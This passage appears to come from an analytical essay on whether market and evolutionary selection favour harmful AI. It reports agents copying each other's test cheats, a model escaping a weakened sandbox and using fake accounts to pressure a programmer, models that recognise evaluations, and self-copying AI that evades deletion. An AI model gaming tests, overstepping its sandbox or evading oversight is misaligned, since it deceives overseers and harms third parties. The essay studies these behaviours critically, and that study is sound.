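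If a company tested all five messages and dropped those that made users want to quit, the hint would be the obvious one to keep. User resistance would then remove only the clumsy forms of manipulation and leave the most effective one.

However, the table combines two experiments with different participants, and neither followed anyone for more than one sitting. Users might soon tire of a companion that hinted at a secret every night. A few extra minutes of chat are also worth less to a company than another month's subscription, and De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many of their users in the long run. Their experiments cannot show whether the manipulation speeds up or slows down those departures.

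### Are the people who stay worse off?

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring well-being and continued use together. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of these, 108 had stopped using the service. People who used it more intensively at the start were more likely to stay.

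People who were still heavily involved with their chatbots also reported lower well-being, even after the researchers allowed for how they had felt a year earlier. They spent less time with other people in person, which statistically explained most of the link. The association was weak, and heavy use at the start did not by itself predict lower well-being a year later. The researchers measured the later use, social contact and well-being in the same survey, so people whose lives had gone badly that year might have turned to chatbots as a result.

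The analysis of who left did not include well-being, so it cannot show whether people who felt worse were quicker or slower to quit, the subject of the second premise. Also, nearly two thirds of the original participants did not take the second survey, mostly because they no longer used the website where the researchers had recruited them.

404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) reports on a larger survey, by Gallup, of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, but here too it is unclear which caused which. About 93% had at least one strong friendship in person, so few can have been relying on AI alone.

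Loneliness and the use of AI friends could be correlated because lonely people seek out AI friends or because AI friends make people lonelier. These explanations have opposite implications for selection. In the first case, the app might be relieving a problem it did not create. In the second, the harm would itself increase demand for the app, as with cigarettes.

The randomized study by Ibrahim and colleagues offers some support for the second possibility, because flattery made real social contact slightly less satisfying. It provides no evidence that people withdrew from their friends, at least within three weeks.

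No study seems to have followed ordinary users of an AI product, measured how much it harmed each one, and checked whether those it harmed most were the ones who left. Companies could do this with their existing records and an occasional survey. Until somebody publishes such a study, the second premise is mostly an assumption for harms that users do not notice.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users objected so strongly that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. OpenAI retired it from regular use in ChatGPT in February 2026, 641 days after its release, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). GPT-5 had replaced it as the default after 451 days, so the protests seem to have kept it available for about six months longer.

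Many of the protesters described a personal loss. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they spoke of GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors "cold" and "soulless". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment from a Japanese user who compared the model to a dear friend and had cried all morning.

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 of them, or 27%. Other users had more practical reasons. Some had built their work around the model and lost it without warning, and paying customers objected to losing the right to choose their own tools. Others found GPT-5's manner unpleasant, including one who wrote, "I don't care if your new model is smarter."

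These posts came from people upset enough to write them, so they don't represent ChatGPT's users as a whole. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final retirement in January 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure understates the model's appeal, because people without a subscription could not choose it.

Users' attachment to this model helped it last. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement.

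The protests are much weaker evidence that users defend systems that harm them. Some of the protesters may have benefited from GPT-4o, and the studies of their posts did not measure their well-being. Their attachment also did not keep the model available in the end, because OpenAI controlled every copy. If the company had published the model's weights, users could have kept running it themselves.

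### Models that compete for an audience

In many uses of AI, the person at risk of harm is not the one who chose the system. A shop that uses AI to write advertisements chooses the model, and its customers read the advertisements. If a false claim increases sales, the shop has a reason to keep the model that wrote it.

El and Zou (2025) simulated this kind of competition in *Moloch's Bargain*. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who commented on both versions and chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict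 the audience's comments.

Training usually made the models more successful. With the second method, Llama's sales pitches beat those of the untrained model about 56% of the time, and Qwen's social media posts won 57.5% of the time. But harmful content also became more common in most cases, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The table gives the share of messages with each problem before and after training with the second method, as judged by GPT-4o.

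| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| False product claims in sales pitches | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Encouragement of harmful behavior in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

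One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

El and Zou emphasize relative increases, such as 189% more disinformation in Qwen's posts, but the absolute rates remained low, and Llama's posts became more accurate. Some of the changes also rest on very few messages. For example, an increase from 0.9% to 1.3% of 1,024 sales pitches is about four more false pitches.

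Deception also doesn't seem to be what won over the audience. Llama's rate of false product claims rose by about a third of a percentage point, while its win rate rose by about six points. Even if every additional false claim had turned a loss into a win, that would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. Qwen's false claims also increased, though its sales hardly improved. The false claims look more like a by-product of learning to write livelier pitches. That would be slightly reassuring, since a company could remove them without losing many sales, though it would first have to look for them.

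The result depends partly on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by details such as age, education and income. False product claims and populist rhetoric increased again, but on average, disinformation in campaign statements did not change and encouragement of harmful behavior fell slightly.

To check the simulation, the researchers asked people to compare product descriptions from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. People preferred the trained version's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), close to the simulated result. So the simulated customers were a good guide to which pitch appeals to people at first sight.

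Neither the real nor the simulated customers bought anything, though. Someone who orders a silicone case and receives a plastic one can return it, leave a bad review and avoid the seller. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could punish invented claims this way. Their experiment shows what happens when a model learns only from first impressions, which applies to much advertising and many social media posts but much less to a shop that depends on repeat customers.

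### Are business buyers better at leaving?

A business that buys AI has advantages that an individual user lacks. Suppose one chatbot answers 4% of questions wrongly and another 6%. Someone who asks 20 questions a month will get about one wrong answer from either and cannot tell which is better. A company that checks 5,000 answers from each will find about 200 errors in one set and 300 in the other, a gap far too large to be luck. The company also pays for the errors in refunds, repairs and lost customers.

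Some businesses have changed how they use AI for reasons like these. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service, and the company began hiring people again. It also kept the AI assistant.

Direct evidence on switching is scarce. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed businesses that build on AI models in mid-2025. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier and 23% had made no change. The survey is more than a year old and did not cover harm, but the results suggest that business buyers select mainly among versions from one developer, which may share the same faults.

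Businesses are also strict only about harms that cost them money. A bank will probably drop a chatbot that gives customers unauthorized refunds, but it has less reason to drop one that talks customers out of refunds they are owed, unless they complain or a regulator finds out. Customers could therefore be worse off with a bank that chooses its chatbot carefully than with one that doesn't.

The person who pays and the person who uses the system can also differ outside business. Parents who pay for a tutoring service want their child to learn, while the child may just want the homework finished. Parents may therefore choose a better service than the child would, if they judge it by exam results rather than by how happily the child uses it.

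In other products, the payer has the opposite interest. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, three of the companion apps in the farewell study, showed advertisements. Advertisers pay for attention, so a lonely user who can't bring herself to say goodbye is worth more to them than one who logs off to see friends.

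## Can harmful AI behavior spread without anyone choosing it?

AI systems can also pick up behavior from one another, much as one fruit fly species picked up the P element from another. The behavior can then become more common even if no customer or developer prefers it, whereas advertisers who pay for attention decide what they are buying.

### Agents that copy each other's cheating

Companies increasingly run AI systems as teams of agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents build on each other's work, and the best evidence that bad behavior spreads this way comes from software tasks. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six commercial models and registered the designs and predictions in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, although this total counts some agents once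 for every round they took part in. About four fifths of that total ran on one OpenAI model.

Each agent had to write a program and check it against a set of tests. One test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that gave the wrong answer in that one case.

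When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Agents in teams could read a shared file of each member's code from the previous round, with code that had passed the tests labeled as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of that gap may come from the problems themselves, since a problem that led one agent to cheat would probably lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid therefore also planted cheats in the file. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1. The main model's rate was high even without a cheat to copy because the agents knew that any code passing the tests would be accepted. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

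Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the file, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated too. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Agents could still learn from the rejected code how to pass a test they could not pass honestly.

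Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and no code carried an "accepted" label. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

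Most of the first cheats in each network must have arisen independently, because the planted cheater had only six neighbors, about 3% of the 191 unplanted agents. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when the file was empty. Cheating in the networks therefore came from both copying and a temptation that many agents faced at once. The planted-cheat experiments are better evidence of copying, because they changed only what an agent saw.

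The habit mostly did not outlast the conversation. When agents moved to a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, and in the large networks no agents cheated on the second problem. Warnings from honest agents also worked well if they came before the file marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one already marked as accepted.

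### When copied behavior grows and when it fades

In Vaid's task, nearly every accepted program cheated, so honest programs could not compete. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) used tasks that honest code could pass. They trained small open models until the models learned tricks that made failing tests appear to pass, then gave those models' programs to other models as examples.

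Given five examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each used the trick in more than 70% of their own programs, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Most of the open models rarely copied it, and some may have been unable to.

Hu and colleagues derive a condition for a rare cheat to spread along a chain of agents, where each agent reads k passing programs by the previous one. Its share of all passing programs is multiplied at each step by about

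R = kθ/u

Here θ is the chance that an agent cheats when exactly one of its k examples is a cheat, and u is the chance that it solves the task honestly when none of them is. More examples give an agent more chances to see a cheat, while honest solutions lower the share of cheats among the examples the next agent reads. The cheat spreads if R is greater than 1.

Suppose each agent reads five programs and cheats 10% of the time when one of them is a cheat. If agents can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, R is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If they can solve only 20%, R is 2.5 and cheating spreads. The experiments fit this pattern. Across all tasks, honest work usually diluted the cheats, but on hard tasks the cheating often persisted after the original cheater had left. In one set of chains, cheating increased, and the agents justified it more and more persuasively in their code comments.

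Cheating can also become more common without being copied. Hu and colleagues had AI managers assign each task to one of four agents, based partly on which ones had passed tests before. Several managers that did not cheat themselves still gave more work to the cheating agent than to an honest version of the same model. Reviewers blocked most cheats but also rejected some good programs.

Ideas can spread between agents too. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to write messages that urged agents to adopt a belief and pass it on, and repeatedly revised the ones that spread best. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project. In another, agents met in pairs and forgot each conversation afterwards, so an idea survived only if an agent wrote it in its files.

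Some messages spread through ten such meetings in a row, but harmful ones generally did worse than harmless ones. More capable models tended to resist better, with exceptions, and a short warning about self-spreading ideas stopped nearly all transmission. The messages also changed as agents reworded them. One promoting American dominance became a note about the computer systems the agents ran on. Such altered messages were less harmful than the originals but could spread just as well.

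The researchers created these messages deliberately. Papadopoulos and colleagues also searched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to start such chains but no evidence that any had been very successful.

### Traits hidden in training data

Behavior can spread in a more lasting way when a model is trained on another model's text, because it can learn habits that nobody noticed in the text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an extreme case, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated and extended the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026).

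Cloud and colleagues tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They throw out answers that contain anything but numbers, then train a "student" model on 10,000 of the rest. The student may then name cats as its favorite animal far more often than before, although its training data never mentioned an animal. They found that harmful tendencies could pass through number lists in the same way.

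This probably happens because the teacher's preference slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student that starts with the same weights can imitate those choices by making a similar internal change, which also gives it the preference. Cloud and colleagues found no effect when teacher and student came from different base models, so subliminal learning seems to work only between closely related models.

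Nief and colleagues found further limits. In the open models they studied, the effect appeared only when they trained a small set of added weights, a method called LoRA, and not when they trained all of the model's weights. It was also weak if the added set was too small or too large. The effect usually required similar standing instructions in training and testing. One student model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in only 13% without them.

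They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile by-product of one training method, and the evidence for this is good in open models. But Cloud and colleagues reliably found the effect in OpenAI models trained through the company's service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains them. A developer who filters bad content out of model-generated training data cannot count on having removed every trait of the model that generated it.

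### Personas that users pass on

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez described chatbot characters that seemed to use people to spread. Starting in spring 2025, some users, mostly of GPT-4o, reported that their chatbot had "awakened". These characters talked about consciousness, resonance and spirals. Users posted manifestos on their behalf, campaigned for AI rights, and shared "seeds", prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes a separate search of at least hundreds of Reddit accounts that also found people posting on behalf of AIs.

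Lopez thought that heavy drug use, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism made people more likely to become involved. Lopez based this impression on public posts and had no comparison group. Lopez also did not feel able to say that most cases were harmless, but did not measure how many did harm. Nyx (2026), in *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"*, takes the collection of cases seriously but disputes two of the essay's claims.

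Lopez calls the characters parasitic whether or not users consent to help them. In *Persona Parasitology*, Raymond Douglas (2026) asks what this view predicts, since most earlier discussion had only described the characters. Douglas also acknowledges that the characters differ from biological parasites in important ways.

The characters may resemble each other without having spread from one chatbot to another. Millions of people were talking to the same model, which could have produced the same character for many of them independently. Papadopoulos and colleagues found evidence for this kind of explanation. When they asked a model to write self-spreading messages, 96% of its first attempts mentioned consciousness or persistence, compared with 99% of messages that had gone through rounds of selection. These themes came mostly from the model, not from competition between messages, although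 mentioning them did help some messages spread.

Flattery could explain much of the rest. Lopez believes the chatbots inflated users' sense of their own importance, which is a strong motive for spreading the word. People in online groups also imitate each other, whether or not a chatbot is involved.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some chatbots a seed and others an equally mystical text with no instructions to spread. If both groups produced the same characters, the characters would not depend on the seed. Until somebody runs such a test, the case for true transmission is weaker here than it is for cheating among agents.

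### AI that copies itself

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry fear uncontrolled evolution, which is the most serious possibility but has the least evidence behind it. It would need AI systems that copy themselves with small variations. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves in tests, which they say is "not yet a consequence of evolution" but could make uncontrolled evolution possible. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes another of their concerns, that an AI system might find useful code elsewhere and add it to itself, as bacteria acquire resistance genes from unrelated bacteria.

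Small programs have already evolved in this way in isolation. Around 1990, the biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which short programs copied themselves, sometimes with errors, and competed for memory and processing time. Ray wrote the first program, which was 80 instructions long, and did not choose which of its descendants survived.

Parasites soon appeared. One was only 45 instructions long and had no copying code, so it ran its neighbors' copying code. Programs that resisted the parasites then spread, followed by parasites that overcame the resistance, and later by programs that took processing time from the parasites. Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve when success depends only on copying, but weak evidence about commercial AI, because it had no customers who could reward useful work.

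Ray gave his programs the ability to copy themselves, but this ability can also arise on its own. In *Co-evolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Saurous and colleagues, 2026), the experimenters started with random 32-byte programs, which changed by mutation and by interacting in pairs. Self-copying had to emerge by chance, but useful programs had an advantage because those that solved a mathematical problem got to interact more often.

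If self-copying AI got loose, attempts to remove it could make it harder to remove, the way antibiotics can lead to resistant bacteria. Suppose there are a million copies, 100 of which can evade a security tool that deletes 99.9% of the others. After one sweep, about 1,000 ordinary copies and all 100 resistant ones remain, so the resistant share rises from 0.01% to about 9%. After a second sweep, it is about 99%.

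Boudry accepts this argument but doubts that self-copying agents would cause a catastrophe. He compares them to computer viruses and worms, which have spread since the 1980s without taking over the internet. Security companies have always updated their defenses long before every computer was infected. He expects well-behaved AI systems to hunt down escaped ones in the same way.

The history of computer viruses suggests that total collapse is unlikely but serious damage is possible. NotPetya, a program released in 2017, spread through company networks around the world and cost an estimated $10 billion. Viruses are an imperfect guide to AI, however, because people write nearly all of them. Some viruses alter their own code to disguise themselves, but they don't invent new ways to break into computers, whereas a capable AI system might. But such a system would probably need far more computing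 power than a virus, which would make it easier to find.

### How much harm can a parasite do and still spread?

Boudry also argues that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. The usual explanation is that a parasite which kills its host quickly has less time to reach another. But a parasite that multiplies faster inside its host often does more harm and spreads faster. Selection favors whatever balance produces the most new infections.

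The best balance depends on how easy it is to find new hosts. The table compares two invented strains of a disease.

| | Mild strain | Harsh strain |
|---|---|---|
| New hosts infected per day | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Average length of an infection | 20 days | 5 days |
| New hosts per infection | 4 | 2.5 |
| Daily growth in infections while new hosts are plentiful | 15% | 30% |
| New hosts per infection when only a third of contacts can catch it | 1.3 | 0.8 |

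Each strain's daily growth rate is the rate of new infections minus the rate at which existing ones end, which is 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15 for the mild strain and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the harsh one. While almost everyone is uninfected, the harsh strain grows twice as fast, because its early victims infect others before they die. Once uninfected hosts are scarce, each harsh infection causes fewer than one new infection, and only the mild strain persists. A parasite that passes quickly between hosts can therefore do more damage, at least while it is spreading into a new population.

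The classic natural test is the myxoma virus, which scientists released in Australia in 1950 to reduce the number of rabbits. The first strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, milder strains had largely replaced it, because their hosts lived longer and mosquitoes had more time to carry the virus to other rabbits. But many of these strains still killed 70% to 95% of infected rabbits. Selection had made the virus less deadly only as far as this helped it spread.

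Boudry is probably right that parasites seldom wipe out a host species on their own. The main exceptions are parasites that can survive without that host, so they can keep spreading after it dies out. By most estimates, a fungus that lives harmlessly on some amphibians has helped drive dozens of other amphibian species to extinction. Chestnut blight killed billions of American chestnut trees and persists partly because it can also live on oaks.

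Selection favors keeping the host healthy much more strongly in a parasite that passes only from parent to child than in one that can also spread to other hosts. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) considers AI devices that families hand down in this way. Such a device would leave more copies if it helped its owners have and raise children. The spread of today's AI systems does not depend on how well any family does this.

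### What plays the part of the host's death?

The host's death limits a parasite only because it stops the parasite from spreading. The table gives the nearest equivalent in each AI case.

| What spreads | Who bears the harm | What stops it from spreading |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating among agents | The owner of the software | Somebody removes the cheat from shared files |
| Traits in training data | Users of the new model | A developer discards the data or the model |
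| Chatbot personas | Users and people close to them | Users stop sharing, or the company retires the model |
| Self-copying AI | Owners of computers and people it exploits | Somebody finds and deletes the copies |

Shutting an agent down does little to stop a cheat that is already in a shared file, since the agent's work on a task ends anyway. Other agents can copy the cheat within minutes, but the software may not fail until months later, so harm to its owner comes too late to slow the spread unless someone checks the code first. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes research on whether deleting rejected cheats would help.

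A trait spreads more slowly through training data, because each step requires a developer to train a new model. This leaves more time to discover the harm, but the developer has to notice the trait and trace it to the data before using the new model to write data for the next one.

The trade-off suggests that personas that spread through public posts will tend to do more harm than those that survive only in a long private relationship. A public persona can exhaust its users and still spread if they post enough seeds first, whereas a private one depends on its user coming back. Lopez's cases cannot test this prediction because they come from public posts, which leave out users who kept their chatbot to themselves.

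Existing computer worms show the same two strategies, although their programmers chose them. NotPetya made computers unusable within about an hour, but by then it had often spread through the rest of the network. Conficker, a worm from 2008, did little visible damage to most of the machines it infected, and it was still on hundreds of thousands of them a decade later. A self-copying AI that used only spare computing power and defrauded strangers would likewise give the computer's owner little reason to look for it.

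## Can developers, courts and regulators turn selection against harm?

If the owner of an infected computer has no reason to look for the program, someone else has to. In animals, the other genes, which Leigh compared to a parliament, form a majority that suppresses drivers. AI has no such built-in majority. Developers can retrain a model, courts can make a company pay for harm, and regulators can punish or forbid a practice, but they must first notice the harm and have a reason to stop it.

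### Fewer misuses of a weakened sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic had good reason to worry about what its models do when they can get past such limits. In 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code.

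Anthropic paused its own cybersecurity tests after that summer's incidents. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company moved the riskiest test environments to stronger isolation and had unreleased models look for ways out so that engineers could close them. Anthropic then resumed the tests.

The company also measures the behavior directly. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help them finish. The instructions may stress urgency but never permit the model to leave the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios. Two updates later, Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*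 (Pogorelec, 2026).

The newest models still crossed the boundary, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but they seldom used what they found, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). A Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026), uses a stricter measure, the use of outside resources without a reasonable justification. The rate was 25.8% for Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and between 0.6% and 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. Anthropic thinks training examples and practice at respecting limits may have helped, but it has not determined the cause.

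Progress against one fault does not guarantee progress against others. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to lie.

Some of the most effective measures left the models unchanged. When the instructions described the sandbox, stated its limits and told the model to stop and report if it lacked permission, attempts to reach outside the sandbox fell by 68% to 96%. Anthropic then added a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each command. With all three measures, unjustified use fell to 0.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5 and to zero for the other five models. But if a customer runs Mythos 5 without these measures, the old behavior returns.

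### Better behavior or better recognition of tests?

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs in one set of pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. This complicates the good news about the model, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently otherwise.

Car regulators have faced this problem. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides. University researchers exposed the gap by measuring exhaust as the cars drove on ordinary roads.

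A low average misuse rate can hide a lot of bad behavior if a model nearly always suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of scenarios and never misbehaves in those. An overall misuse rate of 3.1% would mean it misbehaved in about 78% of the scenarios it took to be real (0.031/0.04). This is not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the 3.1% and the 96% come from different tests, and a model can consider that it is in a test without believing it or acting on it.

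A stricter measure is how often there are signs that awareness of a test influenced something the model did. Anthropic found such signs inside Mythos 5.2 in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says very little about how this awareness changes behavior, or even whether it makes behavior better or worse.

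Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 were almost equally aware of being tested in the audits, but Mythos 5.1 made unjustified use of outside resources in 12.7% of sandbox scenarios and Opus 5.5 in at most 1.6%. If the two models were also about equally good at recognizing the sandbox test, greater awareness can't explain Opus 5.5's lower rate. Training may have taught Opus 5.5 to respect limits in general, or only when it suspects a test.

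AISI and Anthropic have disagreed about whether newer models behave better than Mythos 5 because of better training or because they are aware of being tested. Repeating a 2025 experiment on a newer model could help settle this. Anthropic researchers weakened the internal signals that Claude Sonnet 4.5 used to represent a situation as a test, and it misbehaved somewhat more. If they did the same to Mythos 5.2 in the weakened sandboxes and its misuse stayed near 3%, better training would be a much more likely explanation for the improvement.

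Records of ordinary use are another check, since ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. But monitoring can count only the misbehavior it detects.

### Character.AI: lawsuits, bankruptcy and a sale

Courts act on companies, which then decide what to do about their models. In October 2024, for example, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in Florida over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had killed himself after months of intense attachment to one of its characters. More families sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of Garcia's claims go forward and declined to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

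In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. The following January, Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No court had yet found either company liable. The threat of a trial and pressure from politicians and regulators seem to have been enough to change the product for minors.

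Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (October 2026) mentions the lawsuits over the deaths of minors, but how much the lawsuits contributed to the bankruptcy is unclear. The company must also have lost users when it barred teenagers, and running chatbots is expensive.

Character.AI's assets included users' chats with its characters, often held in confidence. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of these chats (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, November 2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company said the service would keep running and user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18 (*Character.ai Announces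 Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, December 2026).

The original company failed, but its product will probably survive. The riskiest use, open-ended chat between minors and characters, ended almost a year before the bankruptcy, at least for minors the age checks catch. The announced plan doesn't change how the characters talk to adults. In the farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues, Character.AI's companions put emotional pressure on departing users in 26.5% of conversations, and a new owner that needs to earn back $32 million has a reason not to change this.

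Bankruptcy can also weaken a court's power over a product. In a sale under section 363 of the US bankruptcy code, the buyer usually takes the assets free of most claims against the seller. People with unresolved lawsuits have to seek a share of whatever money remains. The buyer is still liable for harm it does itself, so the law can still discourage harm, but this requires new cases against the buyer.

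Investors can take a warning from the $32 million price, which is about 3% of the billion dollars at which they once valued the company. But the warning came late, because the people who gained most from the product's growth had been paid before the company collapsed. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in 2024 in the deal that rehired the founders, and much of that went to shareholders.

### What regulators have done

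The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices without a new AI law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports on a separate investigation that began in the summer of 2026. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* reports that later in October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

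An inquiry can change a company's behavior before any penalty, because lawyers cost money and documents may become public. Anthropic has said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. Whether those changes would help users depends on what the agency objects to. An investigation of safety incidents also gives companies a reason to keep fewer records of such incidents.

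Some US states have laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users every three hours that they are not talking to a human. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on suicide and adds protections for minors, such as reminders to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

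There is little evidence yet on whether these laws work. California requires chatbot companies to begin reporting to the state in July 2027 how often they referred users to crisis services. Even then, a rise in referrals could mean either that chatbots had become better at spotting people in danger or that more people were in danger.

An earlier case in Italy shows that pressure from a regulator may produce a quick change that does not last. In February 2023 the country's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing risks to minors and emotionally fragile people. The same month, Replika's maker removed erotic roleplay for all its users. The timing suggests that the order contributed, but doesn't prove it. Many users were distraught, and in March the company restored the feature for those who had joined before February, which shows how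 hard it is to suppress something that paying customers want.

Some school districts have gone further by banning whole categories of product. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) reports that New York City banned student use of generative AI in elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. It is too early to measure the effect on learning. New York had blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 but lifted the block about four months later. Students can also use chatbots at home. In a Common Sense Media survey reported by OPB in October 2026, nearly half of American children aged 9 to 12 had used an AI chatbot or companion.

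A blanket ban also treats all products alike, so it doesn't select among them. In the Turkish experiment, a chatbot that gave answers reduced what students learned, while one that gave hints largely avoided the loss. If a district bought only tutors that passed such a test, companies would have a reason to build more like the one that gave hints. Banning both kinds protects students from the harmful ones during school hours but doesn't give companies that incentive.

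### Does control select for whatever evades it?

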